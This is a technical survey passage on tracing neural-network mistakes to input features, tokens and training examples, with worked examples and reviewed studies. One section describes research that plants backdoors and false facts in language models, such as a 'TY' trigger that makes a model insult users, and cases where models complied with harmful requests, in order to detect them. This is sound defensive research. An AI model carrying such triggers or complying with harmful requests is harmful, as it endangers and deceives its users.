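Absolute values also hide whether a feature was too strong or too weak. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, avoided this by searching for a small change ω to the values h in the last hidden layer that restores the correct label. They minimised

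L(h + ω) + λ₁|ω|₁ + λ₂|ω|₂

where the last two terms penalise large changes. A positive entry in ω means that the image had too little of a feature, and a negative entry means too much. For the husky, the search would raise the ear unit and lower the snow unit by equal amounts, because both changes move the contrast equally.

In a network trained on 102 kinds of flower, Ju and colleagues found a unit for the class "sweet pea" that responded to a watermark in the training pictures. They picked three suspicious units by eye from the top 30 for the network's worst class and retrained the last layer to rely on them less. Accuracy on that class rose from 33.3% to 58.3%, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. As with SpRAy, a person has to judge which features are irrelevant.

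A successful repair is weak evidence that the fault was in the repaired part. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimised edits to 16 random attention heads (the parallel parts of attention layers) often made a language model as truthful as edits to 16 heads chosen for their apparent link to truthfulness. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found no correlation between where a fact seems to be stored in a language model and where edits to that fact succeed.

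### Finding the training images behind a mistake

Weight gradients also connect a wrong prediction to training data. Suppose the network takes one training step of size η on example a. Its weights change by −η∇L_a, so the loss on a test image b changes by approximately

ΔL_b ≈ −η ∇L_a · ∇L_b

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on a helps with b. If they point in opposite directions, it does harm. To stop examples with large gradients from dominating, one can use the cosine of the angle between them:

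S(a, b) = cos(∇L_a, ∇L_b)

For the weights of the last layer, each derivative is the error signal at a logit times a hidden value, so S is the cosine between the two examples' error signals times the cosine between their hidden values. A training photograph of a wolf with an ear value of 0.5 and a snow value of 2 has hidden values similar to the misclassified husky's, but its error signal points the opposite way. Its score is S = −0.98, which makes it the harmful example. A husky with an ear value of 1 and no snow gets 0.45.

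Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a step to find which part of a training image matters. They differentiated S with respect to the image's pixels and drew the result as a heatmap, averaging over slightly noisy copies to smooth it.

One of their classifiers misclassified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked somewhat like the sheep and a picture of both a dog and a sheep, in which the heatmap highlighted the dog. A heatmap of the misclassified sheep alone could not have linked the error to these training images.

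The method can also expose a spurious feature that is missing from the test image. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in such a picture, since there was no square to highlight. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square. The same approach might have helped with the horse classifier that depended on a source tag.

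Bacha and George tested the heatmaps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They kept only part of an influential image, replaced the rest with the average colour, took one training step on it and measured the change in the loss on the test image. The table shows the average over 1,000 pairs of images, with negative numbers meaning improvement:

| Share of pixels kept | Random pixels | Highlighted pixels |
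|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Highlighted pixels helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. But the test used only helpful images, not the harmful ones that would explain an error. The network had not trained on any of the test images, so the test measured what one more training step would do. To explain a mistake, a developer needs to know what earlier steps did.

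Like other gradients, the pixel gradient of S can be small for the features that contribute most. For the wolf in the snow, snow accounts for most of the resemblance to the husky, but the derivative of S is −0.10 for the ears and only 0.03 for the snow. A heatmap of absolute values would highlight the ears, because making them clearer would bring the two pictures' proportions closer together.

Influence functions, an older alternative, estimate the effect of giving a training example more weight and then training to completion. They multiply the two gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Bacha and George found that influence functions often selected outliers and images with a high loss, while the cosine score selected images that looked like the test image. The similar-looking images are easier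 to understand, but their resemblance does not establish that they caused the error.

### Planted faults in language models

A language model has billions of weights, and storing a gradient of that size for every training example is impractical. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, instead used the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each token in a given layer. Their method, representation gradient tracing or RepT, describes each example z by joining two lists:

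h(z) = [H_last, g_first]

H_last is the representation of the prompt's last token, which should summarise the request. g_first is the loss gradient with respect to the representation at the answer's first token, which indicates how that representation would have to change to start the answer. The influence score is the cosine between h for the training example and h for the faulty output. Li and colleagues took these vectors from the layer whose representation differed most from the previous layer's, or from the last layer if none stood out.

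To find the responsible words within a training example, RepT scales the gradient at each answer token to length 1, adds up these gradients over the faulty answer, and multiplies the sum with the gradient at each token of the training answer:

I_t = (Σ_i ĝ_test,i) · ĝ_train,t

Li and colleagues planted four faults in the training data of several models. Some examples contained harmful answers, and others taught the model to insult the user whenever a prompt began with "TY". Two further sets replaced silver with "Na", the symbol for sodium, and Canada with Korea. In Llama-2 7B, the faults appeared in 78% to 100% of test cases after training on the planted data, and in less than 1% without it. The table shows how many of the 100 highest-ranked training examples were planted ones:

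| Planted fault | Share of training data | Best earlier method | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 42.5% | 99.6% |
| Insults after "TY" | 5% | 8.5% | 99.9% |
| Silver becomes "Na" | 10% | 39.1% | 93.9% |
| Canada becomes Korea | 10% | 33.8% | 92.0% |

When the model answered that the element with atomic number 47 was Na, the token scores highlighted "Na" in training sentences about Roman coins and malleable metals. When all of the model's weights were trained, RepT took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 hours for LESS, an established method based on weight gradients.

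These numbers are impressive, but the problem was easy because the planted examples in each set had a lot in common, such as the prefix "TY" or the wrong word "Na". A simple text search might have found many of them. All the methods compared used gradients, so the results do not show how much RepT adds to such a search. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet tested faults that arise from many examples together, such as subtle biases.

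Similar gradients can also reflect similar wording or layout. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five tests in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. Different tests in the same format had weight gradients with a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, while the same test in two different kinds of format had a cosine similarity close to 0. A search based on weight gradients could therefore wrongly identify training examples as causes when they only share the faulty answer's format. RepT uses a different gradient, but its reliance on the first answer token might make it sensitive to a shared opening phrase.

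Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and found that gradient size was another misleading signal. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method that used that information.

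### Retraining without the suspected examples

A more demanding test is to remove the suspected examples and retrain the model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used this test on a fault that nobody had planted. The open language model OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. This happened during preference training, in which each example pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one.

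Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared the model's internal activity for harmful answers and refusals, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference between the accepted and the rejected answer. This method needs no gradients. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than an adapted version of LESS, which uses gradients. Goodfire's method also took about a tenth of the computation. The adapted LESS did better only when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs.

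In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the two answers instead of removing the pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed.

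## Tracing a wrong token in a language model

An image classifier makes one prediction per picture, so it is clear which prediction to trace. A language model generates its answer one token at a time and uses each token as input for the next. A failed answer of 500 tokens therefore involves 500 predictions, most of which may be sensible given the text before them. If a model writes a departure time as 9:00 instead of 8:00, every later line of its calculation can follow correctly from the wrong time. To trace the failure, a developer has to find the token where the answer went wrong. They also need a token that would have been right there, and there may be several because correct answers can be worded differently.

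Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures from ordinary benchmarks rather than on short prompts written for the purpose. They used Qwen3, a family of open language models whose names include the number of weights (Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion).

### From a failed answer to a pair of tokens

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Average input tokens | Failures | With a usable token pair |
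|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow precise instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Act as an agent in simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Solve mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Write short programs | Qwen3-0.6B | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

Four stronger language models each read the failed answer to identify the first wrong token. People then checked the cases where at least two of the four agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens at most three positions apart in 87% to 89%. Once a wrong token is part of the input, a model tends to continue from it, so a contrast taken even three positions too late can show why the model continued its mistake instead of why it made it.

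To find the correct alternative, Tan and colleagues went through the model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that position and took the first one that put the answer back on a correct course. If none did, they tried the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, and if those failed too, they chose a token by hand. They dropped pairs whose logits differed by 1 or less, partly because rounding error can shift a difference by about 0.5.

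The search for an alternative token removed the most cases, including 67.3% of the IFEval failures and 68% of those on GAIA2. On EvalPlus, 43.3% of failures dropped out earlier because nobody could identify a first wrong token. The results therefore describe only failures that one different token can repair. If a model lacks the knowledge a question needs, or starts with a plan that cannot work, no such token exists and the failure is not in the sample.

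The exact choice of alternative seems to matter less. The researchers tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same.

### Sending the contrast back between layers

To predict the next token, a language model takes the last token's internal representation in the final layer, also called its hidden state h, and multiplies it by a separate list of weights w for each token in the vocabulary. The contrast is

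Δℓ = z_wrong − z_right = h · (w_wrong − w_right)

For example, if h = (2, 1) and the weights are (3, 1) for a comma and (1, 2) for "and", the logits are 7 and 4. The difference between the weights is (2, −1), and its dot product with h is 4 − 1 = 3.

Tan and colleagues propagated this contrast backward through the model with AttnLRP, the form of relevance propagation with special rules for attention layers. In practice, AttnLRP multiplies hidden states by a modified gradient, so one backward pass produces a heatmap of the input tokens and a score for every token in every layer. A positive score means support for the wrong token, and a negative score means support for the alternative.

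These scores do not reveal the route that the relevance took. To find it, the researchers built an attribution graph, which has a node for each token in each layer and weighted connections between the layers. Let g_j be the gradient of the contrast at token j in an upper layer, and h_j the hidden state there. They held g_j fixed, sent the single number h_j · g_j back to a lower layer, and gave the connection from token i the weight

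A_ji = Σ_k h_ik · ∂(h_j · g_j) / ∂h_ik

where k runs over the numbers in the lower hidden state. Suppose an upper state has the single value 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 3 coming from two lower tokens, and its stored gradient is 0.4. Its relevance is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The connection from a gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the connection from b gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which together make up the 2.

Doing this one token at a time takes a backward pass for every upper token. Tan and colleagues instead put B identical copies of the lower layer in one batch and sent the signal of a different upper token through each copy, which reduces the number of passes from n to n/B, rounded up. On Qwen3-0.6B with 252 tokens, a batch of 16 reduced the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds but used about 16 times as much memory. With 1,508 tokens, the best batch size was 8, and the time fell only from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds.

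They then simplified the graph by removing nodes with a relevance below 0.01, keeping only the strongest connections that made up 85% of the total between two layers, and deleting everything without a path to the final prediction. They also summed the numbers in each hidden state to get one score per node. Summing keeps the graph readable, but opposite contributions within a hidden state cancel out.

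### What the heatmaps explained

Two people read the results and sorted the failures into those the heatmap explained, those only the graph explained, and those neither explained. The heatmap explained most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Many MATH errors remained unexplained even with the graph.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues report that the heatmap explained 34 of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. They describe these 57 as all the usable cases from the three benchmarks, although the rates in the table imply about 145. The first round of labelling gives a rough breakdown by benchmark. The readers assigned a failure pattern only to explained cases, and they did so for 18 of 21 failures on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH.

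The most common pattern, found in 70% of 20 IFEval failures, was too little weight on a relevant token. Another 5% showed too much weight on an irrelevant token, and 25% showed both. The researchers had switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. With thinking on, the share showing only too little weight on a relevant token fell to 58%, but the patterns ranked in the same order.

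In one IFEval prompt, the user asks for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style with no commas. Qwen3-0.6B generated "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have been consistent with the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt clearly counted against the comma in Qwen3-4B's heatmap, but not in Qwen3-0.6B's.

Judging that a token got "too little weight" requires either an opinion about how much weight it should have or a better model for comparison. Here even the basic description is uncertain, because Tan and colleagues also report, in a comparison of methods on the same prompt, that AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". Both statements can be true if "commas" had a large positive score, but then the instruction made the comma more likely, which is a different fault from the model ignoring the instruction.

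Qwen3-0.6B gave too much weight to one token in a programming task. The task was to write a function that lists the even digits between two numbers, a and b, given in either order. The model began its loop with "range(a" instead of "range(min", so the program fails when a is the larger number. In the model's heatmap, the token "(a" in the first line of the function had a high score. The same token contributed much less in Qwen3-8B.

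At first, the two readers agreed on which of the three groups a failure belonged to in 71% of cases on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus. Their agreement on failure patterns ranged from 39% to 58%. After they discussed the definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% for groups and 83% for patterns, but the paper doesn't report later figures for the other two benchmarks. Two other readers could have settled on different definitions and reported different shares.

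### "First" instead of an opening bracket

Another IFEval prompt asked for two names for a tonic, written in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly. It should then have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First" instead. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for the opening brackets, which made "First" about 190 times as probable.

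The heatmap showed strong scores on both sides, so Tan and colleagues turned to the graph. Up to layer 15, the scores of "First" and the brackets in the prompt grew at a similar rate. At layer 16, the brackets' score jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute value and overtook that of "First", as relevance from nearby words such as "brackets" was added to it. "First" made large contributions to the final prediction at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the brackets did so at layers 22 and 24, with "First" contributing more in total.

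This describes how the model came to favor the wrong token, but not why. The model may simply have kept copying the prompt, where the sentence after the request begins with "First". Replacing "First" with another word would test this, since a model that was copying should then write the new word.

Even the graph did not help explain some numerical errors. When computing 1.0175 to the power of 20, Qwen3-0.6B correctly wrote "1.4" but then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such an error requires separate scores for the numbers in each hidden state. In another MATH case, the graph traced most of the preference to the marker at the start of the text and very little to the reasoning. Such markers often get large scores whatever the text contains, so the heatmaps leave them out of the colour scale.

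The researchers also tried to sort the failures into types by the structure of the 23 graphs they built for cases the heatmap had not explained, but found no clear groups. The largest changes consistently occurred around layers 20 to 26 of 28, and the researchers recommend targeting the last six to eight layers when correcting errors. But they looked for these changes only in failures, so a choice between two tokens may form late in the network whether it is right or wrong.

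### How many tokens to remove

For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Cases in which the wrong token lost its lead |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The two kinds of relevance propagation did clearly better than the gradient. But a case counted as fixed when any other token became the top prediction, even another wrong one, and the researchers did not mask random tokens for comparison. The test also suits the less common diagnosis, a token with too much weight, because masking can remove such a token but can't give more weight to an instruction that the model neglected.

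### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues next ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of the 0.6B model. Most of the contrasts fell, and many became negative, meaning the larger model ranked the right token above the wrong one. The scores of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all shifted in favour of the right token. Where the larger models still made the error, the scores hardly changed.

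They found a similar development during training. They collected IFEval failures from Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model, after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and followed them through twelve later checkpoints. The contrast fell most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. These drops came mainly from the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's score fell more steadily. Reinforcement learning at the end changed little.

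Tan and colleagues take these shifts as evidence that larger models and further training improve the use of the prompt. Part of the result follows from their choice of cases in which the first model strongly preferred a wrong token. Any other model, even one no better, would make some of its mistakes elsewhere and so have a lower average contrast on these cases. The steep drop right after the checkpoint that supplied the failures fits this selection effect. The total of the scores also tends to follow the contrast, so it should turn negative when the error disappears. The change in each part of the prompt's share of the total is more informative. Running the small model on the large model's failures would show how much of the remaining change comes from the selection.

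### Arithmetic errors at a finer grain

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built more detailed graphs for Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced parts of each layer with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate those parts using only a few active features. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as multiplication.

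In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found 5 + 9 = 14 but then computed 7 × 14 = 98 instead of first adding 7. The graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are two chosen examples, and the researchers call the method a proof of concept.

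They also trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graphs, such as the number of active features. Given one wrong and one correct arithmetic step, it rated the wrong one as more suspicious 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that did not use graphs. On word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on word problems, so a graph that looks faulty in one task may look normal in another.

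### When the visible error comes too late

The first wrong token in the text may not be where the answer began to fail. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, searched for the turning point without judging the text at all. At each position in a mathematical answer, they let the model finish 64 times and recorded the share p of correct results. They called token t a cliff token if

p_(t−1) − p_t > 0.1 + 1.645 · √([p_(t−1)(1 − p_(t−1)) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / 64)

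The term with the square root allows for chance variation among the 64 attempts.

Sometimes the cliff token is the visible error. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a 7 instead of a 3 when listing the prime factors of 1,092, and its chance of success collapsed at that token. But in an answer by Qwen3-4B, the chance fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Both drops exceeded the threshold of 0.24, yet neither token was part of the miscalculation, the number 443. The model later wrote "But wait", corrected its arithmetic and got the right answer. About a third of the 358 answers that contained a cliff token still ended correctly.

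To check the cliffs in failed answers, Ko and colleagues generated new endings from just before and just after the first cliff token. On school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of attempts that started before the token and 23% that started after it. Because the endings were new samples, this confirms that many of the drops are real, but it otherwise adds little, since a cliff token is defined by a drop in the chance of success. Some false alarms are likely, because noise alone crosses the threshold at roughly three positions in a thousand if the true chance of success stays at 0.5. *Forking Fast* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates real turning points from noise with fewer samples.

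A cliff can arise in three ways. The model may be almost certain of the harmful token, may rank it first with some doubt, or may rank another token first and write the harmful one only because chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. The third type made up 53% of the cliffs for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% for Qwen3-8B. If the token ranked first was a good one, the contrast is negative and there is no preference for the wrong token to trace. Tan and colleagues avoided this by always having the model write its highest-ranked token.

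A developer could use repeated sampling to find the turning point and then trace a contrast there. However, the sampling took 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 answers, or about two and a half GPU-hours each. It also finds no turning point if the model had almost no chance of success to begin with.

After finding the right token, we still have to account for influence that passes through text the model itself generated. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds up influence along these indirect routes. Suppose a final answer gets 0.2 of its influence directly from a number in the prompt and 0.8 from an intermediate result, which in turn gets 0.5 of its influence from that number. The number's total influence is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, three times its direct share. The method uses only positive influences, so it cannot show what made an error less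 likely.

### Hallucinations about pictures and documents

Models that take images and text sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each piece of the image and each word affected a generated token. The score adds up the absolute values of the logit's derivatives, so it can't show whether an input raised or lowered the logit. It also does not compare the token with a correct alternative.

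The model mPLUG-Owl2 listed a dining table in a photograph that showed a rubbish pile with white chairs but no table. The same piece of the image had the most influence on both "table" and "chair". In 200 photographs that showed chairs or a table but not both, the model added the missing object in 47 (23.5%). In 15 of those 47, the two words shared their most influential piece. Wang and colleagues call this common, but to interpret the 15 cases, one would also need to know how often the words for two objects that are both in a picture share a piece.

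Their correction makes a second prediction from the text and only those pieces of the image that belong to objects already mentioned. It then subtracts part of this prediction from the original:

ẑ = (1 + α) · z − α · z_mentioned

The gradients set α so that the rest of the image has about as much influence as the text. On mPLUG-Owl2, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 59.2% to 45.0%. About half of this drop came from a rule that stops long descriptions early, since the share was 52.3% without it. The method needs about twice the computation and hardly helped a model that already relied more on the image than on the text.

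*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) uses the correct answer. If a model wrongly says that an object is present, the method looks for the regions that would support "no". Removing a small part of the input often corrected the answer.

Models sometimes add unsupported details when answering from supplied documents. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) used relevance propagation to examine which parts of the text each word in such answers depended on. Linking words such as "the" depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while words with real content also depended on distant parts of the text. Invented details, like linking words, depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, as if the model had written them only to continue it.

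*HalluSAE* (2026) uses the contrast between a wrong and a correct token to score internal features. It multiplies each feature's effect on the output by w_wrong − w_right and keeps the 100 strongest of 131,072. *HalluSAE* calls these features "mechanistically responsible" for hallucinations, but the score measures only their direct effect on the output, not their effect through later layers.

### Failing tokens in computer code

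Wrong tokens are easier to find when a correct answer exists. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, repaired models that write outdated code after a software library has changed. Their method, Astra, feeds the model a correct program and, at each position, subtracts the logit of the strongest competing token from the logit of the correct next token. The token counts as failing if the difference is below 5.

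In one example, a function no longer accepts a setting called "loop". The correct program closes the parenthesis, but the model predicts a comma, which would let it add the old setting. Each prediction starts from correct text, so an early mistake doesn't affect later ones. But the method also counts a token as failing when the model chooses correctly by a narrow margin, or when it would have written a different program that works equally well. This helps explain why the method found an average of 85 to 293 failing tokens per task, counted over four wordings of the prompt.

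The method then scores each neuron j by its direct contribution to the contrasts at the failing tokens:

S_j = Σ_t |k_jt · (c_t · w_j) / s_t|

Here k_jt is the neuron's activity, w_j is what it adds to the hidden state, c_t is the difference between the weights of the two tokens, and s_t is a scaling factor. Gu and colleagues compared the highest-scoring neurons with those that would contribute most to a repair that could change any neuron. The two groups shared only 15% to 20% of their combined members, compared with about 2% for unrelated groups. A neuron gets a high score if it already affects the choice between the tokens, but it only has to be active at the right moment to be useful for a repair, since the repair can change what it adds.

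The scores were still a good way to choose neurons for the repair. After repair, 61.1% of OpenCoder-8B's Python programs passed their tests, compared with 25.0% and 27.9% when the neurons were chosen by two gradient methods. For OxCoder-9B, the differences were not significant. Across all models and tasks, 66.7% of programs passed, up from 20.1% before the repair and compared with 48.4% for the best earlier method. The repair had used a correct solution to the same task in different words, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model would use the changed function in a new program.

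### Larger models

None of the models in the study by Tan and colleagues had more than 8 billion weights, and a stronger model might rarely fail to follow an instruction about commas. In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers applied attribution graphs to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features that make the model decline to answer by default, and others that suppress those features when the prompt contains a familiar name. A hallucination can occur when the name is familiar but the model has not learned the relevant fact. The model then produces a wrong token because it did not decline to answer, and a contrast between two possible facts would not reveal this cause.

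Tracing is also harder when an error spans several tokens, and the graphs take work to read. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) traces a whole phrase by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and its tests included Phi-3, a model with 14 billion weights. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading by grouping features with similar effects and having a language model describe each group. When a prompt tricked Llama 3.1 8B into giving harmful advice, the system found groups of features behind the response, and changing their activity changed the model's behaviour.

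*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which parts of a model matter instead of computing this from one backward pass. It scored higher than AttnLRP on all ten tests of how well a method finds the attention heads and other components behind a prediction, including tests of grammar and simple arithmetic.

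## When a highlighted feature is a cause of the error

It is easy to take a bright region on a heatmap for the cause of a mistake. That reading can contain four different claims:

- **Sensitivity:** a small change in the feature would change the output for this input.
- **Share:** the method gave the feature part of the score.
- **Necessity:** the error would disappear without the feature.
- **Defect:** the feature reveals the fault in the weights or training data that produced the error.

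A feature can meet one of these and fail the rest. Sarpong and Commey make a related distinction between attribution, which divides up a prediction relative to some reference, and a causal effect, which is how the prediction changes when someone intervenes on a feature. They add that attributions measure causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

### Two patches of snow

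Suppose a photograph of a husky has snow on the left (x1) and on the right (x2), each measured from 0 to 1. The contrast between "wolf" and "husky" is

m = 0.5 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

and the network errs when m is above 0. In the photograph both patches are at 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and m = 0.5.

The gradient is zero for both patches because the contrast m has saturated, so slightly less snow doesn't change it. Integrated gradients splits the increase in m, from −0.5 at a snowless baseline to 0.5, equally between the patches and gives each 0.5. Removing either patch alone leaves m at 0.5, but removing both lowers it to −0.5 and corrects the error.

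Either patch is therefore enough to cause the error, and neither is necessary. The equal shares do not reveal this, since a network that needs both patches can produce the same shares:

| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast m | 0.5 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5 |
| Gradient at the photograph | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
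| m without one patch | 0.5, still wrong | −0.5, correct |
| m without both patches | −0.5, correct | −0.5, correct |

None of these figures shows where the defect is. If a developer changes the constant 0.5 in the first network to −0.1, the photograph gets the right label, but the gradient and the shares stay the same, because the constant cancels when one subtracts the baseline's output. This change would also make the network label every picture "husky". The fault could be the weights on snow, or a training set in which nearly all the wolves stood in snow.

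### Corrections too small to see

Another way to look for a cause is to search for a small change that corrects the answer. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) calls inputs "hypocritical examples" if they are within a small distance of a misclassified input and the model classifies them correctly. They are easy to find by following the loss gradient.

A picture might have 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and the contrast's slopes might have an average size of 0.02. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the contrast then reduces it by about 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. That is enough to correct the prediction for a husky with a contrast of 1, although nobody would notice the difference and all the snow is still there. The correction shows that the network is sensitive to a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, but it doesn't show what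 caused the original error.

Saliency maps can also fail to show a change that causes an error. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) compared the maps for a correctly classified photograph of a red-winged blackbird and an adversarial version, altered to make the network misclassify it. The two maps looked much the same.

Small corrections are more useful when each feature has a meaning of its own. Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained two classifiers to recognise attacks from records of network connections. For each misclassified record x, they searched for the closest record x̂ with the correct label, minimising

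(x̂ − x)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x)

where Q sets how much a change in each feature costs. In a two-dimensional plot, the corrected records covered the originals so closely that one could not tell them apart. But the average change had a clear pattern. To make the classifiers accept normal connections they had mistaken for denial-of-service attacks, the search lengthened the connections, added successful logins and reduced the number of connections to the same host. All the misclassified normal connections had lasted zero seconds. That makes duration a good suspect, though one would also want to know how many correctly classified normal connections lasted zero seconds.

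The answer also depends on what the search counts as a small change. In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) corrected misclassified 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. A typical correction changed 55.3 of the 64 pixels when they penalised only the distance from the original, and 2.7 when they also penalised changing weakly correlated pixels together. Both kinds of correction produce the right label, so getting the right label does not show which one better explains the error. The smaller correction is easier to read and test, but it is small because of the added penalty, and the network may still have relied on many pixels.

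In the network where either patch of snow is enough, the closest correction lowers both patches by 0.75, which shows that they act together. However, a search that follows the gradient from the photograph would never find this correction, because the gradient there is zero.

### Evidence that is absent

If a hood hides the husky's ears, there is nothing to remove, and gradient times input gives the ears a score of 0, as it does any feature with a value of 0. Other methods can detect the missing ears. Suppose the contrast is m = 0.5 − x1, where x1 measures the visible ears and is 0 in this photograph. The plain gradient is −1, so making more of the ears visible would lower the contrast. Integrated gradients also works if the baseline is a typical husky with x1 = 1, which has a contrast of −0.5. The ears then get (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, the whole difference in contrast between the two pictures.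 To test this diagnosis, a developer has to add ears, and any x1 above 0.5 corrects the answer.

The choice of zero point matters here too. Marino and colleagues had subtracted each feature's average before training, so a duration of zero seconds normally reached the classifiers as a negative number. Gradient times input could have highlighted that value, but not if the classifiers had used raw seconds, because the product would have been zero.

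### The impossibility theorem

These examples use functions chosen to make a point. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the gap between shares and behaviour is general for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, whose output can here be an average over many inputs.
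- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

The theorem concerns how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. Some of the baseline must lie outside this interval, as a black baseline does for any pixel brighter than δ. The class of possible models must also be able to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with a few linear pieces outside it, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

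Now suppose a developer wants to know whether more snow would raise or lower the contrast, and decides from the scores alone. Sensitivity, here in its statistical meaning, is the chance of answering "raise" when that is true. Specificity is the chance of answering "lower" when that is true. Both refer to the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

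Someone who ignores the scores and guesses "raise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches this limit. Using the scores is therefore not guaranteed to work better than guessing.

A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Completeness fixes the feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the function does in between. Suppose a photograph has a snow value of 2 and the baseline is 0. In one network the contrast is x/2, where x is the snow value, and in another it is x up to 1.5 and 3 − x after that. Both contrasts are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph, so snow scores 1 in both networks. Yet slightly less snow would reduce the first network's error and increase the second's. The general proof changes the function outside the interval to give the score any chosen value, and linearity extends the argument to many features.

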